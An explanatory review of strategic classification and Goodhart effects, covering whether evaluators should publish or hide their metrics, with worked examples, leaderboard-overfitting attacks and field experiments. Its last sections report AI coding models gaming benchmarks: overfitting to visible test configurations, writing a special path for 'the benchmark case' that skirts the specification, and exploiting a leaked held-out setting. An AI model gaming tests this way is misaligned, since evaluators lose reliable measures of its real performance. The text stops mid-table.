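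Refitting doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the predictions of an evaluator that keeps refitting alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They prove that refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards like a bowl. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the data respond, $\beta$ is how smooth the error function is (a lower value is smoother), and $\gamma$ is how steeply it curves. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If people respond only weakly, the stable point is also close to the best one. These theorems don't cover a hard cut-off like the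 college's, where an applicant is either admitted or rejected.

A simple example of theirs shows another way an evaluator can end up with small errors. Suppose a feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the chance of some outcome is $0.5$ plus or minus $0.2$ accordingly. The evaluator predicts $0.5$ plus or minus $\theta$, and its prediction pushes the real chance a further $0.2\,\theta$ in the same direction, much as a bank that expects a default may charge more interest, making default more likely. Refitting leads to $\theta = 0.25$, where the prediction equals the true chance. But the average squared error is lowest at about $0.33$, because exaggerated predictions push people towards more extreme outcomes, which are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and it can improve an evaluator's record without measuring people any better.

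*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats this problem as central to the Lucas critique. The college cannot learn from a cut-off of 0.6 what will happen at 0.7, just as Lucas's economist could not learn from years of 2% inflation what would happen once everyone expected 4%. An evaluator that only refits has no model of how people will respond, and as a result the college gets 10% of its decisions wrong.

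As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, and they and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. For example, if a traffic service forecasts that a share $p$ of drivers will use a certain road, and the forecast puts some of them off, the actual share might be $0.8 - 0.5p$. A forecast of 80% would then be wrong, since only 40% would come, but a forecast of about 53% would be right. Some correct forecast always exists if the outcome is a proportion and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, though a correct forecast may still leave the road busier than the service would like.

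### When some agents game better than others

The college could undo the gaming because everyone had the same ability to game. Suppose instead that only half of the applicants can raise their scores, and that this ability is unrelated to their quality. At a cut-off of 0.5, the college wrongly admits the half of the 0.3 to 0.5 group who can game, or 10% of the population. At 0.7, it wrongly rejects the half of the 0.5 to 0.7 group who can't, which is also 10%. At any cut-off in between, it makes some errors of each kind, which add up to 10%.

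| Published cut-off | Errors if everyone can game | Errors if half can game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% wrongly admitted | 10% wrongly admitted |
| 0.6 | 10% wrongly admitted | 5% wrongly admitted, 5% wrongly rejected |
| 0.7 | none | 10% wrongly rejected |

No cut-off outside this range does better. If 90% of the population could game, a cut-off of 0.7 would misclassify only 2%, as would a cut-off of 0.5 if 10% could. The college is worst off when half the population can game, because it is then least able to infer from a score of 0.7 whether the applicant started at 0.7 or 0.5.

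The harm done by publishing the rule depends on who can game it. If applicants could neither see nor guess the cut-off and so did not game, the college could set it at 0.5 and make no errors. If everyone can game equally well, the college can publish the rule and stay just as accurate by raising the cut-off to 0.7, but this burdens the qualified applicants who must now game to get in. If only half can game, publishing the rule makes at least 10% of the decisions wrong. Models in which agents cannot see the rule must also include the agents' guesses about it.

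The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik made the general point in *Muddled Information* (2019). In their model, agents differ both in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, a high score says less about the first and more about the second. In a simplified version, an agent's score $S$ is its quality $q$ plus the stakes $s$ times its gaming ability $g$:

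$$S = q + s\,g$$

If quality and gaming ability are independent and vary equally, the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality is

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

This share is 1 when the stakes are 0, 1/2 when they are 1, 1/5 when they are 2 and 1/10 when they are 3. At stakes of 3, nine-tenths of the variance comes from gaming ability. But if everyone had the same gaming ability, the term $s\,g$ would add the same amount to every score, and the evaluator could subtract it however high the stakes were.

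The simplified version exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that the evaluator goes on rewarding scores as generously as before. A sensible evaluator trusts them less, which reduces the reward for gaming. Let $w$ be the weight the evaluator puts on the score, so that an agent with a score one point higher gets an estimate $w$ points higher. Agents then game in proportion to $s\,w$ instead of $s$. If the evaluator always uses the weight that best fits the data it receives, $w$ has to satisfy

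$$w = \frac{1}{1+s^2w^2}$$

At stakes of 2, the solution is $w = 0.5$, and 50% of the variance in scores comes from quality instead of 20%. At stakes of 3, the share is about 40% instead of 10%.

This best-fitting weight is like a stable point in performative prediction, since the evaluator has no reason to change it given the data it sees. Frankel and Kartik's later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), shows that the evaluator can do better by committing to a rule that responds less to the score. In the simplified model with stakes of 2, the best weight to commit to is about 0.42. Agents game less at this weight, so the share of the score's variance that comes from quality rises from 50% to 59%. The evaluator gives these more informative scores less weight than would fit them best, but its average squared error still falls from 50% of the variance in quality to 46%.

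Such a rule can be hard to keep. Once the scores have arrived, the best-fitting weight for them is 0.59, and an evaluator that cares about accuracy will be tempted to use it. If agents expect this, they will game more, and the advantage disappears. The evaluator therefore has to commit to the rule's weight in advance, for example by publishing it in a form that can't easily be revised. The advice applies only when agents differ in gaming ability and have something at stake, since otherwise there is no reason to discount the scores. It is also based only on accuracy and leaves out the burden of gaming on the agents.

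### Neglected tasks and real improvement

A metric can also fail when nobody fakes the score. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent with several tasks, only some of which the evaluator can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, half on arithmetic, which the test covers, and half on independent thinking, which it doesn't. The teacher finds both equally tiring. If the school adds even a small bonus for arithmetic scores, the teacher earns more from an hour spent on arithmetic, and so stops teaching independent thinking.

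The children learn more arithmetic, so a held-out arithmetic test would confirm the gain. They lose out on things no test covers, as with the Soviet factories that made real nails of the wrong size. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best choice even when the evaluator can measure one of the tasks perfectly. This extreme result depends on the two tasks competing directly for the teacher's time. If lessons in independent thinking also helped with arithmetic, a bonus for arithmetic might encourage both.

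Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, note that researchers have mostly modelled gaming and improvement separately. The same college cut-off has very different effects in the two kinds of model. Suppose applicants raise their scores by studying, which increases their quality by the same amount. At a cut-off of 0.5, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 studies until they are qualified, so the college can admit 70% of the population without error. At 0.7, the cut-off that defended perfectly against gaming, those people can't reach it and have no reason to study, so only 50% end up qualified. Gaming and studying would produce the same scores, so the college can't choose the right policy without other evidence of what the applicants did.

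In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan ask when a rule can make agents choose to improve. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework marks by 2 points each, an hour of preparing to cheat raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, by 3. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both marks count equally, the student studies, because studying earns 4 points an hour while cheating or copying earns 3.

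But if studying raised each mark by only 1 point, no weights would get the student to study, because 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would earn the same marks as an hour of studying. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a rule can induce an activity only if no other mix of activities produces marks at least as good with less effort. If any rule works, a weighted sum of the marks will work too.

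Disclosure helps the evaluator here because the weights influence agents only if agents know them. A student who doesn't know that homework counts will cheat on the test. This advantage depends on improvement being the agent's easiest way to get a high total, which someone has to check.

### What the models assume about agents

Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) observe in *Strategic Classification with Externalities* that the standard literature assumes the evaluator knows how hard it is for agents to change their features. This is a strong assumption, since the college's 0.7 was right only because applicants could add exactly 0.2. Cohen and colleagues model agents who arrive one at a time and can each choose among at most $k$ possible changes. They begin with an evaluator that knows which changes are possible. If it also sees each agent's original features before it sets the rule, the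 worst-case number of mistakes is about $\log k$ times what it would be without gaming. If it must set the rule first and then sees only the changed features, the number grows roughly in proportion to $k$. With 1,000 possible changes, $k$ is about a hundred times as large as $\log k$, so seeing the original features first can help a great deal.

Cohen and colleagues then weaken the assumption that the evaluator knows which changes are possible. The evaluator now knows only that the true pattern is on a finite list of candidates. It can still learn a good rule if it sees agents' features both before and after they react, but the longer the list, the more data it may need.

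Hossain and colleagues mainly question another assumption, that agents don't affect one another. If every parent buys books for the attic, the price of books goes up. If many applicants from one school claim to be top of their class, the college will notice and investigate. In these cases gaming becomes more expensive or riskier as more people do it. A college that measured the 0.2 when few people gamed might then find that a cut-off of 0.7 rejects some qualified applicants.

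Agents also have to know the rule before they can respond to it. Milli and colleagues point out that people rarely understand a new classifier perfectly, and mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off gradually as such knowledge spreads. Their advice implies that a rule can be more or less public, since an officially public rule may take years to become common knowledge.

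Even agents who know the rule may not respond as the models predict. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao et al., 2026) replaces the perfectly rational agent with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. These agents give more weight to losses than to equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overestimate small chances. An evaluator that expects rational agents can therefore make mistakes.

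In over-defence, the evaluator guards against gaming that doesn't happen. If applicants feel the cost of gaming twice as strongly as the college expects, they add at most 0.1, and the cut-off of 0.7 rejects everyone with quality between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 10% of the population. If nobody games at all, it wrongly rejects 20%, as many as the naive cut-off of 0.5 wrongly admitted when everyone gamed. In under-defence, agents game more than a rational person would. If applicants are so afraid of rejection that they add up to 0.3, people with quality between 0.4 and 0.5 get in.

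Lv and colleagues propose training the classifier on these more realistic responses, and report that it performs robustly on synthetic and real-world datasets. But an evaluator can't tell from their theory alone which of the two errors it will face. Loss aversion can discourage gaming if an applicant thinks of the effort as the loss, or encourage it if the applicant already counts on a place and thinks of rejection as the loss. The college would have to find out which of these its own applicants see as the loss before it knew whether 0.7 was too high or too low.

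## Theory on whether to publish or hide the metric

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant suggests secrecy as a partial defence, as when an employer doesn't tell its employees which metrics it uses to evaluate them. Secrecy works best when agents can't guess the metric. Garrabrant doubts it would stop a superintelligent agent, which could presumably work out the metric from other evidence.

Ordinary people often try to work out a hidden metric. In Germany, a project gathered data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, use this example to argue that people respond to a hidden rule by learning what they can about it and gaming the rule as they understand it. An evaluator that hides its rule should therefore expect agents to have partly mistaken beliefs about it, and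 whether secrecy helps depends largely on what those mistakes lead agents to do.

### When applicants guess the cut-off

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the evaluator's error when it hides its rule minus its error when it publishes the same rule. If $f$ is the rule and $\hat f$ is what agents believe it to be, then

$$POP = \text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

A positive price means that hiding the rule makes the evaluator less accurate. In the college example, where every applicant can add up to 0.2 to their score, a published cut-off of 0.7 produces no errors. Suppose the college hides it and everyone believes it is 0.65. Applicants with a quality between 0.45 and 0.65 raise their scores only to 0.65, and those between 0.65 and 0.7 leave theirs unchanged because they think they already meet the cut-off. All of them miss the real one. The applicants' mistake of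 0.05 therefore leads the college to reject every qualified applicant with a quality below 0.7, a fifth of the population.

The result is very different if the college hides the ordinary cut-off of 0.5:

| True cut-off | Published | Hidden, believed 0.05 too low | Hidden, believed 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no errors | 20% wrongly rejected | 5% wrongly rejected |
| 0.5 | 20% wrongly admitted | no errors | 15% wrongly admitted |

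Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes the result only for people the published rule would have accepted. Secrecy therefore helps when most of the people it keeps out are unqualified, as with a cut-off of 0.5, and hurts when most are qualified, as with 0.7. A college that raises its cut-off to 0.7 has already corrected for gaming. Hiding the cut-off as well corrects for the same gaming twice, and 0.7 was right only because qualified applicants would know to aim for it.

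In the simulations, each agent learned the rule from a limited number of past decisions. In an artificial population, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when agents saw only a few decisions. The increase levelled off at about 30 points from around 100 decisions onwards, even though agents' estimates of the rule were almost perfect by then. Agents who game the rule move just far enough to pass the cut-off they have estimated, so a tiny error can leave many of them just short of the real one. With 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4, where it remained even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. These applicants were simulated, and decisions about them were judged against the platform's own risk scores, not repayments, so the experiment doesn't measure how secrecy would affect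 a real lender.

The evaluator in these simulations also chose its rule as if applicants knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator could learn a suitable hidden rule if it knew exactly how agents would respond. In practice, hiding the rule makes it harder for the evaluator to predict their response.

### Learning from misinformed agents

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges agents one at a time and revises its rule as it learns. The paper represents the changes agents can make to their features as a graph. Each point is a profile (a complete set of features), and an arrow from one profile to another means that an agent with the first can imitate the second. The largest number of profiles that can imitate any single profile is $k_{\text{in}}$.

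In each round the decision-maker chooses a rule, and an agent arrives and moves to a profile within its reach or stays where it is. The decision-maker sees only the final profile, makes its decision, and then learns whether the agent was qualified. If the rule is public, an agent moves only if this will get it accepted. If the rule is hidden, agents know only the earlier rules, much like students who can look up a university's past cut-offs. They respond to a weighted average of these:

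$$\tilde h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + \gamma h_{t-2} + \gamma^2 h_{t-3} + \dots}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous round's rule, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how long agents' memories are. After many rounds, the latest rule they know has about half the total weight if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and about a tenth if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Shao and colleagues show that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about $k_{\text{in}}$ in some settings and by about $1/(1-\gamma)$ in others (2 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9). They give a method that limits the increase to roughly the product of the two factors, but they have not shown that both factors can apply in full at once.

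The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ arises because misinformed agents move in ways that hide who they are. Suppose a lender knows that one of three types of borrower is creditworthy, but not which, and that all three look alike once they take out a store card. The lender starts by rejecting everyone. If it publishes this rule, a creditworthy borrower gains nothing from the card and applies without it. The lender wrongly rejects her, then learns which type is creditworthy and makes no further mistakes. If it hides the rule, she may take out the card, hoping it will help. The lender makes the same mistake but learns nothing, because she could be any of the three types. It may have to rule out the types one by one, which with 100 types could mean about 100 mistakes instead of one.

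Shao and colleagues also show that the same thing can happen under a published rule if agents with no chance of acceptance move anyway. The pointless movement causes the damage, and agents have a reason to move this way when the rule is hidden.

The other factor is agents' memory of old rules. Suppose qualified applicants can submit either an essay or a project, while unqualified ones can submit only an essay. A college has accepted essays for years, then switches to projects without telling anyone. Qualified applicants keep submitting essays until the new rule has more than half the weight in their memory. The college wrongly rejects the first seven if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the first 69 if it is 0.99. It would have rejected none of them if it had announced the switch. Shao and colleagues propose changing the rule only after repeated mistakes, 12 of them when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that agents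 have time to catch up. This works by letting agents learn the rule, which gives up much of the secrecy.

These results cover the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the order of the agents and how they choose between options that look equally good. The decision-maker also uses no randomness, so the opponent can predict its next rule. An ordinary sequence of applicants might do far less damage. The model also assumes that the decision-maker learns whether the applicants it rejected were qualified, which a lender rarely does.

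The result also assumes that some rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it, which is a more important assumption for the question of disclosure. This excludes the college where only half the applicants can game the metric, because even the best published cut-off there gets 10% of decisions wrong. Secrecy can help most in cases like that, so the result is better evidence that secrecy can backfire than that publishing is generally more accurate.

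### When uncertainty helps the evaluator

Agents who are unsure of the rule may decide that gaming isn't worth the effort. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth just enough to justify raising a score by 1. Everyone who starts at 1 or above can therefore reach even the highest possible cut-off, 2, so an evaluator that publishes it gets 45% of its decisions wrong.

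Now suppose the evaluator uses a cut-off of 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Moving from 1.8 to 2 would cost an applicant 0.2 and raise their estimated chance of passing by only 0.1. Only applicants who start above 1.9 find it worthwhile to move up to 2, and the evaluator makes no errors.

In this example, the evaluator does as well by saying nothing as by announcing that the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, because applicants already believe that. A partial announcement can do better than silence if applicants' beliefs are further from the truth. Suppose they give a 50% chance to a cut-off of 1, 45% to 1.8 and 5% to 2. The last step then raises their chance of acceptance by only 0.05, so qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 don't take it, and the evaluator wrongly rejects 2.5% of the population. If the evaluator truthfully announces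 that the cut-off is at least 1.8, applicants again give a 90% chance to 1.8 and 10% to 2, and the errors disappear.

This works only if all applicants have the same beliefs and the evaluator knows what they are. It also works best the first time, because everyone who stopped at 1.8 fails and next year's applicants are likely to hear about it.

Randomness can keep agents uncertain of the outcome even when they know the policy. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* describes a population in which half the people are at level 1 and unqualified, half are at level 2 and qualified, and moving up takes effort worth half the value of acceptance. Any rule without randomness gets at least half of its decisions wrong. If it accepts only level 2, everyone at level 1 moves up, and the evaluator can't respond in the usual way by raising the cut-off because there is no level 3.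 Suppose the evaluator instead announces that it will accept everyone at level 2 and a random half of those at level 1. Moving up now raises a person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is only enough to offset the effort, so nobody at level 1 moves up and the error falls to 25%.

But the evaluator has to keep its promise. Once everyone has stayed at their true level, it could avoid all errors by accepting only level 2, and if people expect it to do that, they will move up. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, every random rule that beats the best fixed rule creates this temptation. It also points out that the law may require an institution to treat applicants with identical features the same way. Noisier features can sometimes have a similar benefit, and the paper suggests that an institution may find them easier to commit to because a regulator can restrict the information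 it receives.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best random rule can be more accurate than the best fixed one. It is never less accurate, because a fixed rule is a random rule that always makes the same choice.

An evaluator that picks its rule at random must also decide whether to reveal its pick before agents respond. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, favour revealing it. They cite an earlier result that if the evaluator hides its pick, its excess mistakes over the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of agents. Revealing the pick can make them grow more slowly. When a perfect rule exists, their own method occasionally accepts everyone, so that agents have no reason to change and the evaluator sees their true features. They find that such randomness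 can reduce mistakes when there are fairly few agents, but that over long enough runs it cannot beat the known worst-case limit for rules without randomness.

This result and the example with two levels, where the evaluator gains by hiding its pick, answer different questions. In the example, if people at level 1 knew in advance that the evaluator would accept only level 2 this time, they would move up, and the error would return to 50%. That evaluator already knows its population and how hard gaming is, while Hutton and colleagues consider one that is still learning and faces the worst possible sequence of agents. Hiding the pick can therefore be better in the first situation without being a safe general policy.

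### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

An evaluator can publish its scoring method and still hide the test items. Competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, work roughly this way. Participants see the test cases but not the correct labels. They submit predicted labels and receive a score, and each score reveals a little about the hidden labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a participant could exploit published scores without any knowledge of the subject. The participant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 4,000 items, 1,000 random lists should produce a final entry that scores about 61%, by a rough calculation, although the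 participant would get 50% on new items. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places didn't prevent this.

Blum and Hardt's proof also suggests a limit on how bad the problem can get. If a participant receives $B$ bits of feedback, meaning the equivalent of $B$ yes-or-no answers, then any fixed strategy can lead to at most $2^B$ different final entries. For a single entry chosen in advance, the chance that its score on $n$ items is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up this chance over all the possible entries gives

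$$2^{B+1}e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

This becomes small only once $\varepsilon$ is larger than roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$. With 100 bits of feedback and 10,000 items, $\sqrt{B/n}$ is 0.1, and including the constants puts the possible inflation at about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparable figure for one entry chosen without feedback is about 0.014. The random attack would inflate the score by about 0.02 after 100 submissions. To halve the possible inflation, an organiser needs four times as many items or a quarter of the feedback.

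The bound does not depend on how clever the participant is, which partly answers Garrabrant's doubt about more capable agents. Even a superintelligent participant cannot overfit beyond this limit if the scores are its only source of information about the hidden answers. But it might find another source, or do well on every item of this kind without serving the evaluator's goal.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) extends this reasoning with max-information, an upper limit on how much an analyst has learned about the hidden data. An organiser can keep it low by giving short answers or by using differential privacy, which usually adds noise so that answers depend very little on any single item. The paper shows that an organiser can combine the two methods and still guarantee that results will hold up on new data.

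Blum and Hardt's Ladder works by giving participants less feedback. When a participant submits an entry, the Ladder compares its score with that participant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a margin of 0.05, a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however many entries they submit, so they can't collect the tiny score differences that the random attack uses.

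With ordinary scores, the attack can produce an error that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ submissions scored on $n$ items. The Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 10,000 items and ignoring constants, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the error under ordinary scores from 0.1 to 1, but raises the Ladder's bound only from 0.11 to 0.12. The Ladder therefore helps most when participants submit many entries.

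Blum and Hardt attacked a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin and found only a small bias. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest, where it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Because that contest had little overfitting, the test shows that the Ladder did little harm to honest participants but doesn't show that it would have stopped dishonest ones.

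The simplest version of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each participant and assumes that each has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A more cautious version, also described by Blum and Hardt, avoids this assumption by keeping a record for each place in the ranking. Neither version helps if someone obtains the hidden labels.

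### Reasons to publish besides accuracy

Secrecy can also be unfair, because some people know more than others. Suppose the college hides its cut-off of 0.7, but half the applicants attend schools whose advisers know it, while the rest believe it is 0.65. Two qualified applicants each have a quality of 0.6 and can add 0.2, but only the one with the well-informed adviser gets in, because the other aims for only 0.65. A hidden cut-off of 0.5 would also favour the well-informed schools, by letting in their unqualified pupils.

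Ghalme and colleagues found this kind of inequality in their loan simulation. Among creditworthy applicants who had seen few past decisions, about half would have been approved if they had known the rule but were refused when they had to guess it. They also used Prosper's social network to model what individual users could learn from their contacts. One user would have been approved if she had left her details unchanged, but nearly all her contacts had been refused loans. She concluded that she had to change her details, and the lender refused her because of the change. Another, with few contacts, could have been approved by making a change that was worth the effort, but she wrongly thought it would take too much.

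People also need to know a rule to contest a decision. An applicant with a recorded score of 0.69 has a strong reason to check for a marking error if she knows the cut-off is 0.7, and little reason if she doesn't know how close she came. The college could meet this need by publishing the cut-off only after it has made its decisions, when this year's applicants can no longer game it. Next year's applicants would then know the old rule, as in the model of Shao and colleagues. If the college changed the rule without saying so, some of them would aim at the old one.

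Publishing a metric can also guide people to improve, as when students study because they know that homework counts. The evaluator can do this while revealing only part of the metric. Cohen and colleagues mention a technology firm that tells job candidates its interview will cover lists and binary trees, two standard ways of organising data in a program. Candidates then know what to study but can't memorise the answers, as they could if the firm published the questions.

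## Controlled experiments that reveal or hide the rule

A firm that wanted to know whether it could safely publish its interview questions might show them to a random half of its candidates and later compare how well the people it hired from each group could program. Experiments like this are rare. They need an evaluator willing to use a rule it expects people to game.

### Paying people to look rich

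Many lenders in Kenya decide on small loans with an app that computes a credit score from how applicants use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a similar app and put it on the phones of 1,557 adults in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as how many texts a person sent. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants each week according to how the app classified them. In one week, for example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as having a high income.

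The goal was to pay each person according to their real income, or whichever trait the app was estimating that week. Making extra calls for a few days doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change in phone use that the rule caused was gaming.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) randomly assigned participants to an ordinary or a "robust" rule, and to a hidden or a published version of it. Participants with a hidden rule learned only the trait and the maximum reward. Those with a published rule also saw the formula in plain words, such as how many shillings were added for every ten calls and deducted for every ten texts, and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. The maximum reward was the same for both versions. They explain in an online appendix that participants accepted each week's challenge before seeing which one it was, so they could not turn it down because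 they disliked the rule. No participant faced a hidden rule for a trait after seeing a published rule for that trait.

To build the robust rule, the researchers first had to measure how easily people could fake each kind of behaviour. In earlier weeks they offered random payments for single actions, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and recorded how much people's behaviour changed. In their model, a person who would naturally do $\bar{x}$ of something, and who earns $\beta$ cents for each additional unit, chooses

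$$x = \bar{x} + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

where $c$ is the cost of manipulating that behaviour. The estimate of $c$ was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A payment of one cent per unit would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

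The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, some with PhDs in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such payments. The answers implied a cost for texts about a hundred times too high, and the survey estimates correlated only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, in simulations, rules based on these guesses did much better than the ordinary rule for income and about as well for intelligence.

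The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors and assumes people will go on behaving as before. For income, the rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule uses the weights that should predict best after people react. It cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to fake, and left the payment for calls almost unchanged at 0.542 cents. It also replaced a small payment for incoming texts with a small deduction for evening ones.

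The table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over eight traits. In the control weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour.

| Rule | Control weeks | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Publishing the robust rule raised its error by about 11%. The published robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the hidden ordinary rule's, which is the relevant comparison for a lender that has to give up secrecy but can change its rule at the same time. The study's first version was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which overstates these results.

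Much of the robust rule's advantage came from allowing for differences in gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik's theory would suggest. When the researchers left these differences out of their model, it was no better at predicting which rules would do well than assuming that nobody would react.

The results for income alone are much weaker than the average. The difference between the two published income rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The incentives to game were also tiny. By the model's estimates, a typical participant who saw the ordinary income rule would send about 11 fewer texts and make one more call a week, which would add about 5 cents to a payment that averaged $3.34. The rule also had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. It could reduce the typical error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the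 same amount.

The 23% therefore depends on the other traits. Some of these describe phone use, such as how many texts a person sent in an earlier week, and a rule for such a trait probably relies on behaviour that is easy to fake. A lender that scored only hard-to-fake behaviour might lose much less by publishing its score.

The cost estimates were better for designing a rule than for forecasting the damage from publishing one. For the published ordinary rules, the model predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. An evaluator that trusted the first forecast would have greatly overestimated its need for secrecy.

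### Programs that recognise the test

In Kenya the researchers knew that any reaction was gaming, but an agent that writes computer programs can also raise its score by improving them. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) used a held-out test to check for gaming in programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to make these programs faster on 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography.

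In each round, the model saw the task's specification, the best program so far and its scores, and wrote a new version. An automatic system ran the new version on a few visible configurations (settings such as input size) and kept it only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a held-out configuration, which was not used for scoring. He did not tell the models to game the score, and the specifications asked for programs that worked with any setting.

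In 53 of the runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 20% to 44%.

Nine of the 16 were tuned to the specific configurations that were visible. In one cryptographic task, a setting called the degree was 2 in every visible configuration. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow path for everything else. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations but 10% slower than the original on the held-out one, where the degree was 3. The specification forbade writing such values into the program as fixed constants. The program technically complied because it read the degree from its input before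 checking whether it was 2.

Another program by Opus 4.7 had no such check. It ran about twice as fast as the original on the visible configurations but at a third of the original speed on the held-out one, where a rewritten subroutine used too much of the chip's fastest memory. The held-out configuration never came up in the model's recorded reasoning. This fits John and colleagues' argument that selection by a proxy can do damage without any scheming.

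Two more of the 16 gave wrong answers on code that the visible tests had never run. Three relied on statistical patterns in the visible data or on gains at the smaller sizes. The last two made real improvements, but the original program already ran at nearly the hardware's full speed on the held-out configuration, so there was no room for a gain. The 30% therefore includes at least two cases that were not gaming.

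### When the held-out configuration leaked

Gallego also made a useful mistake by naming the held-out configuration in the specifications for three of the cryptographic tasks. Some models wrote a special code path for that configuration, and their programs passed the held-out test with large gains. The test then measured, at least in part, whether the model had read the specification.

He therefore ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original specifications and once with the held-out configuration removed from everything the models saw, changing nothing else. With the original specifications, which leaked the held-out configuration, four of the nine programs had a special path for it. None of those four pairs of task and model produced a special path once the leak was removed. But the number of programs that passed the held-out test hardly changed, from seven of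 nine with the leak to eight of nine without it.

An evaluator who tracked only the pass rate would have concluded that the leak did no harm. That would have been nearly true on one task, a hashing problem. With the leak, two models wrote special paths for the held-out setting. Without it, they wrote general programs that still ran more than ten times as fast as the original, so the special paths had been unnecessary.

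The results were very different on a task called Kyber, whose held-out configuration used a different modulus, the number on which all its arithmetic depends. The table gives each program's speed on that configuration as a multiple of the original program's speed.

| Model | Leaked | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29 |
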